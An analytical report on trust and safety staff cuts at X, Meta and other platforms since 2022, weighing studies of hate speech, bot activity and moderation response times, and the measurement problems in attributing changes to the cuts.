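# What trust and safety team cuts revealed about the value of in-house safety staff

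## What trust and safety teams do and how they were cut

Trust and safety is the technology industry's name for keeping harmful content and conduct off an online service. Staff write a platform's safety rules, build its detection tools, review content and investigate abuse. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites an industry estimate that more than 100,000 people worldwide do this work. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, counts 40,000 people in "safety and security" combined. The smallest team covered in the UK government's *Technology and Trust and Safety* had ten people.

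From late 2022, Twitter (now X), Meta, Google and TikTok cut many of their trust and safety jobs. The cuts are about as close as anyone has come to a test of what in-house safety staff contribute. AI labs face the same question, since they also employ people to find and limit the dangers of their own products. The effects of the cuts are hard to isolate because, over the same period, some of the companies changed their rules, Twitter changed owners, and users joined and left.

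### The jobs

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* lists about a dozen functions, though one person may cover several at a small company. Content policy staff write the rules on what users may post. Engineers build the machine-learning models that detect violations and the tools for reporting and reviewing posts. Operations staff run the daily review, including training, quality checks and crisis response.

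Content moderators, who decide whether a post breaks the rules, are part of operations. Most work for outside contractors. Meta has paid companies such as Accenture for this work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). A layoff count that covers only a platform's own employees can therefore miss most of its moderators.

Threat investigators look for networks of accounts, such as hundreds of fake profiles run by one group, rather than single posts. Regional public policy staff deal with governments and civil society groups and advise colleagues on local conditions. Data scientists estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on the platform, so a company that cuts them is less able to measure the effects of its other cuts.

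A company can have many content reviewers overall and still have too few in one language. When anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had "only two resource persons" reviewing content in Sinhala, according to a consultancy that Meta hired. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an account by the advocacy group APC, quotes the consultancy.

### One post, from report to decision

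In December 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper, in which rats overrun the city of Knin until a piper drives them out. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb entity in the 1990s war, and the rats stood for ethnic Serbs. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* describes what happened to the video. Meta created the Board to hear appeals, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

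The process began when users reported the Knin video 397 times, 362 of those for hate speech. Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes how software routes each report to a review team by language or type of violation. Software also ranks the queue so that people see the likeliest or most harmful violations first, which is called triage. Meta says the ranking depends on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. When the system is nearly certain of a violation, it may remove the post without human review, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), but the Knin video went to human reviewers.

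Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed the video and found no violation about 40 times, mostly on appeal. Moderators who are unsure can escalate a post to subject specialists or the content policy team, but none did. After enough of these findings, software began closing new reports automatically to spare reviewers the repetition. A user whose report was closed this way appealed to the Board, and another human review cleared the video.

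Meta's content policy team reviewed the video only after the Board selected the case in late January 2022. The team removed it for violating the "spirit" of the hate speech rule, and later decided that it had broken the letter of the rule too. According to the Board, the video drew more than 380,000 views.

The Board picks hard cases, so this one doesn't show how often moderation fails. But the cause of this failure is fairly clear, because the Board concluded that moderators took the rule to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Another forty moderators would presumably have read it the same way. The video needed to reach someone with the power to interpret the rule, and it did so only through an outside body. All of this happened before the cuts began.

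### The cuts, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: Elon Musk had bought Twitter in late October. On 4 November the company laid off about half its employees. Yoel Roth, then its head of content moderation, put the loss in trust and safety at 15%, as Fortune (2022) reported. About a week later some 4,400 of 5,500 contractors lost their jobs, according to Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon*. They included moderators, but also people in recruiting, marketing and real estate.
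- January 2023: Twitter cut teams that handled misinformation policy, global appeals and state media, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*.
- Late 2022 to 2023: Meta shed 21,000 jobs across the company, by the count in the Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*. One casualty was a tool that would have let outside fact-checkers comment on questionable articles. Engineers had spent half a year on it, as AllSides' *Tech layoffs ravage the teams that fight online misinformation and hate speech* (2023) recounts. Meta's main moderation contractor in Africa announced 200 job cuts, and Google reduced Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools, by at least a third, PYMNTS reported in February 2023.
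- January 2025: Meta changed its rules. It relaxed its policy on hateful conduct and began to move away from outside fact-checkers, a step that EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* dates to that month.
- February 2025 and July 2026: TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in two rounds. The earlier one took at least a dozen employees in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In July 2026 the company also shed about 300 jobs in Dublin, an unknown share of them in safety. TikTok called the latest round a reorganisation around "key operating hubs" and did not attribute it to AI.
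- March 2026: Meta (2026) announced that AI systems would take over more content enforcement during the next few years and that it would rely less on outside vendors.
- May 2026: Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Integrity teams, Meta's name for many of its safety staff, were among them, according to a Business Insider report that VCPost (2026) cites. Meta's spokesperson declined to say which teams had shrunk, as Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) noted. The company had planned a second wave for November and called it off, according to a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).
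- June to November 2026: The Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to handle over 90% of the review workload for certain content formats by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) relays the figure, which its headline stretches to moderation as a whole. It is a share of work, and nobody should read it as a share of jobs. In November Meta employees described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people, in a Guardian article that Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes.

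Company-wide layoff totals are a bad guide to how many safety staff were lost. The Shorenstein Center opens its summary with more than 40,000 layoffs at Meta, X and Google, but that number includes every kind of employee.

### Numbers and authority

Safety headcount is the number of people at a company whose main job is safety, under a stated definition. Their authority is their power to delay, change or stop a decision, and to get the information and resources they need. A company can cut either one without cutting the other.

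Twitter did both within a few weeks. Shortly before the November layoffs, it restricted access to its internal tools, including for some of Roth's team. Engadget's *Twitter’s Head of Safety says election integrity is ‘top priority’* quotes posts in which Roth gave security as the reason and said that most of the 2,000-plus front-line moderators could carry on as before. Some safety staff could not do parts of their job, even though headcount had not changed. Days later, the company launched paid verification against the safety team's advice, letting anyone buy the check mark that had previously shown an account's identity was verified. The team's predictions largely came true, and Musk then halted the rollout, Platformer reported. A bigger team would have made no difference if it also lacked the power to delay the launch.

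Twitter's cuts in January 2023 are harder to classify. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, told Reuters that the company had thousands of people on daily moderation and had not cut those teams. It had cut jobs in policy and appeals. Such teams are small, so cutting them barely changes the total headcount, but they decide how thousands of moderators interpret a rule and whether a user can get a wrong decision reversed.

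### What there is to measure

Claims about what followed the cuts rest on several different measures. Volume is the number of rule-breaking posts, whether or not anyone sees them. Reach is how often people see posts, which researchers count in views or approximate by likes and reposts. Prevalence is the share of all content views that fall on rule-breaking content, and companies estimate it by labelling a sample. An invented example has volume rising while prevalence falls:

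| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts (volume) | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Average views of each | 100 | 40 |
| Views of rule-breaking posts (reach) | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| All content views | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The volume of such posts is up by half, but their prevalence is down by 40%, perhaps because the platform has started to rank them lower. A critic who counts posts and a company that reports prevalence would both be right to report opposite trends.

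Meta favours prevalence, which its *Q3 One Pager* (2022) calls the best answer to how safe the platform is. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) gives a decent reason: prevalence includes harmful posts that nobody reported or detected, which a count of removals leaves out. Outsiders can rarely compute it because they lack the data on views. It is also an average, and the people attacked in the extra 5,000 posts may be no better off. Prevalence also depends on the company's rules. If a company permits an insult that it used to forbid, prevalence drops immediately, even though users still see the same posts.

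Enforcement precision is the share of removals that were correct under the platform's own rules. If moderators take down 1,000 posts and 900 of them broke the rules, precision is 90%. Precision does not account for posts that moderators missed, so a depleted team that removes only blatant violations can raise its precision while leaving more harmful posts up.

Median response time is the time within which half of user reports get a decision. It is probably the measure most directly linked to staffing, but it doesn't show how long the slower half of reports take. If five reports take 1, 2, 3, 200 and 400 hours, the median is 3 hours.

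### Separating staff from everything else

A natural experiment is a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if it were a test. They need to know when the change happened and to measure the outcome the same way before and after. They also need either reason to think that nothing else affected the outcome or a comparison group to show what would have happened without the change.

Some widely shared evidence lacks a measurement from before the cuts. The Shorenstein Center states that cuts have increased hate speech and misleading information. Its supporting research includes a test in which 90% of false or misleading election ads got past TikTok's checks, and a survey in which a third of Twitter and Facebook users had come across harmful content. Each covers only one point in time, so neither can establish an increase, let alone one that layoffs caused.

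Where there is a before and an after, the observed change is a sum:

*observed change = effect of fewer staff + effect of changed rules + effect of reinstated accounts + effect of changing users + effect of outside events*

Every term after the staff term is a confounder, something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. The sum is a way to keep track of the terms, but in practice they interact. For example, returning banned accounts probably do more damage when fewer people are watching them.

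Comparing a platform that cut its staff with a similar one that changed nothing removes the effect of outside events, such as elections and wars, that both lived through. Suppose hateful posts rise by 50 per 100,000 on the first platform and by 15 per 100,000 on the second. The difference of 35 per 100,000 still combines the effects of staff cuts, rule changes, reinstated accounts and changes in the platform's users. If the first platform also kept its rules and reinstated no accounts, only the staff cuts and changes in its users are left to explain the difference.

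Good comparison groups are scarce because the companies made cuts at about the same time. Meta and Google were cutting in the same winter as Twitter, and Meta, X and YouTube dropped a total of 17 safety policies between November 2022 and November 2023, according to a count by the advocacy group Free Press that the Shorenstein Center cites. Users who leave one platform also move to its rivals, which changes those platforms too. A comparison within one company may work better. If a contractor stops reviewing content in one language while the rules stay the same everywhere, the other languages can serve as the comparison group.

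Cases in which the rules stayed the same are easier to find. Meta said in March 2026 that its Community Standards would not change with the move to AI review. But new software arrived as reviewers left, so a before-and-after comparison would measure the combined effect of losing reviewers and adding software. The 2020 lockdowns have the advantage that the pandemic sent moderators home, so the timing did not depend on how many a company thought it needed. But platforms also relied more on software and added rules on COVID-19 misinformation. A comparison from that period has to be limited to kinds of content whose rules did not change, and even then it includes the effect of the software.

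Irwin said that some of Twitter's January cuts were in areas without enough volume to justify the staff. If managers cut where they expect the least trouble, a lack of problems afterward is not evidence that they could safely cut elsewhere.

The effect of staff cuts is hardest to isolate at Twitter, because within months of the takeover the new owner had not only cut employees and contractors but also dropped rules, restored suspended accounts and begun selling verification.

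## Hate speech and bots on X before and after the takeover

Outsiders know a good deal about Twitter in the months around the takeover because the company used to let academics download posts for free through an API, an interface that lets outside software request data. Twitter began withdrawing that access in early 2023, and most of the outside evidence stops within a few months.

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) conducted the fullest study, *X under Musk's leadership*. They followed English-language posts from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023, about ten months before Musk completed the purchase on 27 October 2022 and seven months after. They counted hateful posts, the likes those posts received, and signs of automated or coordinated accounts.

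### Counting hateful posts

The word list came from the group's first study of the takeover, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took candidate words from hate forums on Reddit. Three people scored each word from 0 (not hateful) to 2 (always hateful), and the researchers kept the 49 words with a combined score of at least 4. For the 2025 study they dropped one, an insult to people's intelligence, because users often wrote it without attacking any identity group.

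People also quote slurs, object to them, or use them about themselves, so the researchers ran every post through Perspective, Google software that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic. They kept posts that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity and removed those above 0.3 for sexual explicitness. When they checked random posts by hand, 44 of 100 were clearly harmful before filtering and 91 of 100 were after.

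This method misses coded language, images, and any hateful post without a listed word. Three slurs, one each against gay, Black and transgender people, account for over 90% of the weekly totals, so in practice the study measures how often people used those three words as insults.

The team sampled five random five-minute windows a day and scaled the counts up to a full week. These windows cover about one fifty-eighth of each day, so an estimate of 2,179 hateful posts a week is based on about 38 collected posts. The whole sample has only about 3,000 posts, so estimates for single weeks are noisy, but an average over thirty or forty weeks is much steadier.

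To check whether slurs had increased only because posts of every kind had, the researchers collected a baseline of 17 million posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell", words common enough for the sample to represent English-language Twitter as a whole. They lost API access partway through. They had December 2022 posts for only one of the three words, so they left that month out, and for 2023 they had one collection window a day instead of five.

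### The rise in volume

| Estimated posts per week | Before purchase | After purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | +49% |
| With the homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| With the racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| With the transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | +263% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |

The paper rounds the changes in hateful posts to 50%, 30%, 42% and 260%. Hateful posts grew much faster than posts in general, rising about 38% relative to that baseline (1.49 ÷ 1.08).

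In *A Platform Problem*, an article from the institute where some of the researchers work, Cohen (2025) lists the 260% increase among the main results. That figure is based on the least data, a rise from about two sampled posts a week to about seven before scaling. The homophobic slur had the smallest percentage rise but added the most posts.

Hate speech began rising in October, shortly before the purchase, when the old safety team was still in place, so the November layoffs can't explain that initial increase. Hickey and colleagues suspect that users expected looser moderation and acted on it early.

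The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. Twitter also deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy that month, so the figure for transphobic speech combines the effects of the boycott, the rule change and any effect of the staff cuts. Leaving out the highest week lowers the overall increase from about 50% to 44%.

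The researchers call the smaller safety team "a tempting explanation" for the rise but do not claim to have identified a cause. They mention alternatives including the reinstated accounts and the November 2022 midterm elections.

The change in penalties is probably the hardest of these to separate from staffing. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the evidence on moderation at X in *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (2026). He reports that within days of the takeover, Twitter stopped removing hateful posts and began showing them to fewer people instead. Its definition of hate speech stayed largely the same. A safety team of the old size would also have left more hateful posts up if it had applied the new penalties.

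New and returning users are unlikely to account for the whole rise. In their first study, Hickey and colleagues followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The hateful share of their daily posts quadrupled immediately after the purchase. But selecting people who used slurs in those two months over-represents anyone who was having an outburst at the time. This is decent evidence that existing users changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much.

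*Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk's Acquisition* (Miller, Weir and colleagues, 2023) also found an increase in antisemitic posts, using a different method. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, and the firm CASM Technology ran the project, which combined more than twenty machine-learning models to recognise antisemitism rather than relying on a list of slurs. Antisemitic tweets in English rose 106%, from 6,204 a week before the takeover to 12,762 after it.

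The increase lasted until at least February 2023. Those four months of elevated numbers don't fit the explanation given by Twitter's safety chief, who had blamed the first surge in hateful conduct on a "focused, short-term trolling campaign" (Miller, 2023). But an outside event may explain part of the increase, since some of the tweets endorsed antisemitic remarks by public figures such as the rapper Kanye West.

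ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023) also found that 12% of antisemitic tweets from after the takeover were unavailable when researchers tried to collect them again, compared with 6% of those from before. Users may have deleted some of them. If Twitter removed most, it was taking down about four times as many antisemitic tweets a week with a much smaller workforce. The number left up still rose by about 93%, from roughly 5,800 a week to 11,200.

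There is fairly strong evidence that the volume of hateful posts in English rose substantially. But only 31% of posts were in English, so the evidence doesn't cover most of the platform, and safety staff for other languages may have fared better or worse.

### Did more people see them?

Twitter said these counts measured the wrong thing. The dispute began within two weeks of the takeover. Fortune (2022) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, had found one racist slur at three times its 2022 average, while Yoel Roth said the platform had reduced how often people saw hate speech in search and trending topics.

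On 23 November 2022 Musk posted a chart and wrote that hate speech impressions (views) were down by a third from their level before the spike. In December he promised weekly data, but Stray could find only one later chart, from March 2023. Twitter did not publish a definition of hate speech or a method with any of the charts.

Sprinklr, an analytics company that partnered with Twitter, provided the closest thing to an outside check. Using Twitter's list of 300 slurs, it found about 550,000 English tweets from January and February 2023 that contained at least one, according to The Hindu. Its software then classified which of these were hateful, without analyzing images. Tweets it labeled toxic received about a third as many views as the others.

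PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023) gives the figures from Twitter's July 2023 update, which covered January to May. Sprinklr put hate speech at 0.003% of impressions, and Twitter's own model put it at 0.012%. The update also stated that hate speech impressions were 30% lower than before the acquisition. The two models differ by a factor of four on the same platform, so a 30% change could easily come from a change in what the model counts.

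Twitter also said that 99.99% of impressions were of "healthy" content (Fortune, 2023). A large change in the hateful share would barely affect that figure. If the hateful share doubled from 0.006% to 0.012%, the healthy share would still round to 99.99%.

In its last figure on reach, from July 2023, X reported that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct and that they got 81% less reach than a healthy post. Stray argues that outside researchers and Musk may both be right, because the researchers counted posts while Musk was talking about views.

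Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes as an imperfect stand-in. In the 2023 data, which include both, posts with more likes tended to have more views (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical ordering).

Total likes on hateful posts rose 70%, from 4,158 a week to 7,066. The paper's abstract calls this a "doubling", which is wrong by the paper's own numbers. Its baseline figures are even less consistent. The introduction gives a 4% rise in likes and the results section gives 24%, but the weekly totals printed next to that 24% (64.0 million and 84.6 million) work out to 32%. Depending on which figure is right, likes on hateful posts grew by 63%, 37% or 29% relative to the baseline. All three show an increase, but its size is too uncertain to quote with much confidence.

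Hateful posts received more likes in total mostly because there were more of them. The average number of likes per hateful post rose only from 2.4 to 2.7, a borderline statistically significant increase (p = 0.05). Reposts per hateful post did not change significantly. ISD likewise found no appreciable change in engagement per antisemitic tweet. If Twitter had sharply cut the reach of hateful posts, likes per post should have dropped.

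The two accounts are harder to reconcile than Stray suggests. With 49% more hateful posts, total views could fall by 30% only if average views per post fell by 53% (1.49 × 0.47 = 0.70). But likes per post rose by about 13%. For both accounts to be true, hateful posts would have to get about 2.4 times as many likes per view as before the purchase.

The audience became friendlier, at least to some accounts. Barrie (2022), in *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, followed 961 accounts close to far-right networks that had bought verification. After the takeover, they received 70% more retweets and 14% more likes, adjusting for how much they posted. For 933 other accounts that had bought verification, the increases were 28% and 4%. Barrie attributes the increases to sympathetic users joining or becoming more active. Barrie had no view counts, so the data can't rule out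 that likes per view doubled, but they give little reason to think so.

X and its critics also define hate differently and cover somewhat different months, which is probably the best remaining defence of X's figures. Posts that Sprinklr's narrower model classified as hateful might have lost views while the broader set that Hickey and colleagues counted did not.

The 81% and Sprinklr's two-thirds are much weaker evidence than they look, because both compare hateful posts with other posts after the takeover, and neither makes a comparison with the old Twitter. In the data of Hickey and colleagues, hateful posts received 74% fewer likes than baseline posts before the purchase (2.4 against 9.3) and 73% fewer afterwards (2.7 against 10.0). The earlier gap could come from the old company's own ranking, or from slurs often appearing in replies that few people read. When Twitter announced its labels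 in April 2023, it described restricting reach as "one of our existing enforcement actions". Stray goes too far in calling the Sprinklr analysis "direct evidence for the speech-not-reach policy working as advertised".

The 81% reduction in reach also applies only to posts that X labelled. If X labelled a tenth of hateful posts, the average reach of all hateful posts would fall by about 8%. Restricting reach takes the same detection work as removing posts, and a company that has lost the people who do that work will miss posts under either policy.

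X later published figures on suspensions. By Stray's count, the number of accounts suspended for hateful conduct fell 98%, from 104,565 in the first half of 2022 to 2,326 in the second half of 2024. Users filed nearly 67 million reports of hateful conduct in the first half of 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The softer penalties would produce such a drop in suspensions even with a full staff, so the drop reflects the company's enforcement choices and is a poor measure of how many hateful users there were.

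### Bots

Bots are in one way a better test than hate speech of what the safety staff contributed. Musk relaxed the penalties for hate speech, but he had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying", so a failure to reduce bots would be hard to attribute to a more permissive policy.

Nobody outside the company knows which accounts are fake, so Hickey and colleagues looked for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike. They applied three measures to the baseline sample of about 3.1 million accounts.

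- **Hashtag sequence.** Two accounts count as linked if both posted the same three or more hashtags in the same order. This flagged 4,846 accounts. Many promoted World Cup betting with Chinese hashtags inside nonsensical English sentences.
- **Shared reposts.** For accounts with at least ten reposts, the researchers compared which posts each had passed on. An obscure post in common counted for more than a popular one. Accounts in the most similar 0.1% of comparisons counted as coordinated, 3,969 in all. The biggest cluster often posted about the war in Tigray, in Ethiopia.
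- **Shared timing.** The researchers divided time into half-hour slots and compared when accounts with at least ten posts were active, giving extra weight to slots in which few others were. The same 0.1% cut-off flagged 4,374 accounts.

Of the accounts flagged for shared reposts or shared timing, 40% were flagged for both. Almost none of them appeared on the hashtag list.

All three measures can flag accounts that are enthusiastic rather than deceptive. The timing measure flagged the official account of the National Basketball Association, and people campaigning about a war may repost the same things at the same hours without misleading anyone. The cut-off is also a judgement call. A looser cut-off of the top 0.5% would have put 48% of active accounts in the coordinated group on timing alone, so the researchers tightened it after reading some of the accounts.

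Posting by coordinated accounts did not change significantly after the purchase on any of the measures. The likes and reposts they received per post also mostly held steady, although reposts rose for the hashtag group.

As the paper describes it, this comparison covers only accounts that posted both before and after the purchase. It leaves out any network that Twitter shut down at the takeover or that someone created afterwards, so it would miss even a large purge or influx.

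The researchers also scored accounts with Botometer, software that rates from 0 to 5 how automated an account looks. They took 100 random accounts from before the purchase and 100 from after, and the later accounts scored significantly higher. They then drew another 100 from each period, favouring busy accounts, and found no significant difference. There may have been more bot-like accounts after the purchase, but bots did not necessarily write more of the posts.

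The last indicator is cashtags, such as $ETH, which people use to discuss cryptocurrencies and shares. Spammers use them heavily, and accounts that posted them had higher bot scores than random accounts (1.55 versus 0.98). Cashtags became less common during 2022 until the purchase, and more common after it. But cryptocurrency prices fell for most of 2022 and recovered in early 2023, and the recovery would also have brought human speculators back. The paper calls cashtags a weak measure.

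The group's first study had much larger samples, with Botometer scores for 2,677 accounts before the purchase and 7,907 after. Scores for spam bots and fake followers rose, but scores for "astroturf" bots, which fake grassroots political support, fell among ordinary accounts. Hickey and colleagues thought the loss of staff who removed bots was a likely explanation for the overall rise.

They also gave a good reason to doubt it. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots and 200 people leave, the bot share rises from 10% to 12.5% without any new bots. Many users did say they would leave Twitter that autumn. The researchers had also calculated every score after the purchase, when Botometer could no longer rate accounts that Twitter had already banned. This would make the earlier period appear to have fewer bots than it did.

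The evidence supports "no detectable reduction" but does not establish an increase. The 2025 paper is inconsistent on this, with only "no reduction" in its title but a heading stating that the activity of inauthentic accounts increased. Even "no reduction" is a modest finding, since a test that finds no significant change may have missed a real one. The finding counts against Musk's promise, at least for the first seven months, but it doesn't show whether the old team would have done better with the same promise from leadership.

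### Purges since 2024

Since then, nearly all the numbers on bots have come from X. In March 2026, X's Wifredo Fernández testified to the UK House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that the company had permanently suspended 799 million accounts in 2024 for spam and manipulation (*Disinformation diplomacy*, 2026). When an MP pointed out that X had only about 600 million active users, Fernández replied that many suspensions happen before an account posts anything, and that people try to create accounts billions of times a day.

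A suspension count mixes bots that users might have encountered with bots suspended before they became active. It also rises when spammers try harder and when detection improves. Fortune interpreted the growth in banned accounts in 2024 as a sign that abuse had escalated, but X could cite the same growth as a sign that its defences worked.

X's figures are also inconsistent. In an April 2026 letter to MPs, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026) reported that X suspended 465.9 million accounts for "platform manipulation and spam" from October 2023 to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "multiple accounts and coordination" in the following twelve months. For the 2024 total to reach 799 million, X must have suspended at least 333 million accounts in the last three months of that year, which is more than the letter reports for the entire year that began in October 2024.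 The renamed category may be narrower, in which case the apparent fall from 465.9 million to 282.6 million is not a trend.

Individual purges are no easier to interpret:

- In October 2025 X removed 1.7 million bots that were posting spam replies, as Analytics Insight reported.
- In April 2026 it was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, according to Nikita Bier, its head of product, whom Social Media Today quotes. The 282.6 million suspensions in Fernández's letter average about 538 a minute, so either the purge was slower than an ordinary day or Bier was counting something else.
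- In July 2026 it removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to write replies, a figure from Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*.

Bier had announced in March 2026 that most of his team was working on spam. Product engineers can do this work without being counted as trust and safety staff. Fast enforcement also led to errors that month, when a bug in a new spam filter wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours before X fixed it (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

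The size of a bot network is a poor guide to its importance. In August 2026 X announced that its safety team had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, and the announcement got 3.2 million views. X said 200 of the accounts were posting in ways that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched an archive of suspended accounts for these 200. He found 59 accounts and 90 posts about data centres, all from January and with no engagement. X had probably suspended them before they could attract followers.

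If Linvill is right, this was a success for X's detection and a sign that the company could still catch crude networks early. A group of about 1,300 accounts posing as Scottish nationalists did far better, though it was less than a hundredth the size of the Chinese network. The accounts drew 224 million views, according to the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and stopped posting when Iran's internet went down. Fernández said that X found them through a mix of its own detection and outside reports.

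One of the MPs also asked Fernández about a 2024 academic estimate that about 12% of active users were inauthentic. He did not know the research and said X was "quite confident" that its active users were real. Hickey and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that bots made up 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts. The 2024 estimate falls within that range, but the studies may define bots differently, so the figures do not establish that the share has stayed the same.

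### What researchers can no longer check

X replaced free academic access with paid plans. According to Stray, large samples of its posts were available through enterprise contracts starting at $42,000 a month. X has since added a pay-per-use option with no monthly cap, which Fernández recommended to British researchers. It may suit a small study of one hashtag, but because it charges for every post, it is less suited to collecting a baseline like the 2025 study's 17 million posts. The European Commission has fined X, in part for failing to give researchers the data access that EU law requires.

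Nobody has publicly extended the hate speech series beyond 9 June 2023. Stray writes that hateful posting collapsed in the summer of 2023, but the data he cites end before summer had properly begun. It is therefore unknown whether the increase lasted or whether X's later staffing decisions affected it.

Some research continues without the API. Linvill's archive let researchers examine accounts that X had already suspended. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how he and other Clemson researchers have also followed false stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Search data show whether a campaign got people's attention even when the platform won't release its own figures. But this method suits a known campaign with a distinctive story, and researchers can't use it to estimate how many of X's accounts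 are bots or how common slurs are.

The missing baseline is the biggest obstacle to judging what the safety staff contributed. Researchers can't build one after a cut, because they can't collect posts that moderators or users have already deleted. Outsiders can't recover a baseline for reach either, because X began displaying view counts only after the takeover. Any earlier counts that exist are inside the company.

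## Staff numbers and response times that companies had to disclose

Regulators can require companies to disclose figures they would otherwise keep private. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent X a legal notice asking how it dealt with hateful conduct and how many people worked on this. X got two deadline extensions, but its answers still didn't meet the notice's requirements. Even so, eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gave the first detailed breakdown of the staff cuts by type of job.

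| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working for contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

X's 80% cut applies only to engineers. If it had cut 80% of all its safety staff, about 810 people would have been left instead of 2,849. The figures for engineers and for all safety staff are easy to mix up because the regulator eSafety's press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, gives both in the same sentence.

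The 30% figure is uncertain because it is unclear whether X counted moderators in its worldwide total of trust and safety staff. Its Asia-Pacific total must exclude them, since X reported 111 trust and safety staff there but 2,053 moderators. If the worldwide total includes moderators, the number of other safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, a cut of 63%. If it excludes them, the number of other safety staff fell by 30%, and the combined number of safety staff and moderators fell by 23%.

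On either reading, X cut moderators much less than other safety staff, by 13%, from 2,720 to 2,356. That fits Ella Irwin's statement in January 2023 that the company had not cut the teams doing daily moderation. It is harder to reconcile with Platformer's report that 4,400 of 5,500 contractors lost their jobs in November 2022, which would have left 1,100 contractors of every kind. X may have hired moderators again by May, or Platformer's total may not have included people employed by outsourcing firms.

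Losing engineers probably does damage more slowly than losing moderators. Detection software keeps running after its builders leave, but it gets worse as users find ways around it. In May 2023 X had no tool designed to detect pile-ons, in which many accounts attack one person, and it had not tested whether its recommendation system amplified hateful posts. But the old Twitter may have had the same gaps.

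X's loss of formal contact with Indigenous organisations in Australia is easier to trace to the cuts, because such contact is public policy work. X went from one safety employee and three public policy employees in the country to none. It told eSafety that between losing these staff and May 2023 it had no formal contact with any organisation representing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although it had worked with many of them before.

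### Slower answers to user reports

X also disclosed how long it took to answer user reports of hateful conduct. The median response time for posts rose from 10 hours in the nine months before the takeover to 12 hours in the seven months after it. For direct messages, it rose from 16 to 28 hours.

The loss of moderators could have caused this, but the remaining moderators also had more reports to handle. According to eSafety, there were about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in Australia before the takeover and 830,000 after it. The later period was shorter, so daily reports rose by about 23%, from 3,100 to 3,800. If reports rose as much in other countries, each remaining moderator had about 42% more to handle, and more of that increase came from the growth in reports than from the loss of moderators.

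Reinstated accounts may have generated some of the extra reports. X reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which eSafety understands to be the Australian ones, and 194 of these had been banned for hateful conduct. X did not monitor any of the reinstated accounts more closely afterward.

Response times may have risen more for messages (75%) than for posts (20%) because messages depended more heavily on people. X used software to find hateful posts but had none for hateful messages. In the sixteen months that the notice covers, it identified 18 hateful messages, all through user reports. The lack of software can't explain the slowdown by itself, since X had none before the takeover either, but it meant that losing staff would slow responses to messages more.

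Triage could have widened the gap. A public post can reach thousands of people and a message usually reaches one, so a system that ranks reports by likely spread will put most messages near the back of the queue. If a team can decide 100 reports an hour and 70 urgent ones arrive, it has time for 30 less urgent ones. Cutting the team by 13% lowers its capacity to 87 reports an hour, which leaves time for only 17 less urgent ones, 43% fewer than before.

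Access to private messages may also have mattered. Companies have good reason to limit who can read them, and X lost a much larger share of its own moderators than of its contractors. If employees handled most reports about private messages, responses to them would have slowed more. This is a guess, since X did not say which staff reviewed which reports.

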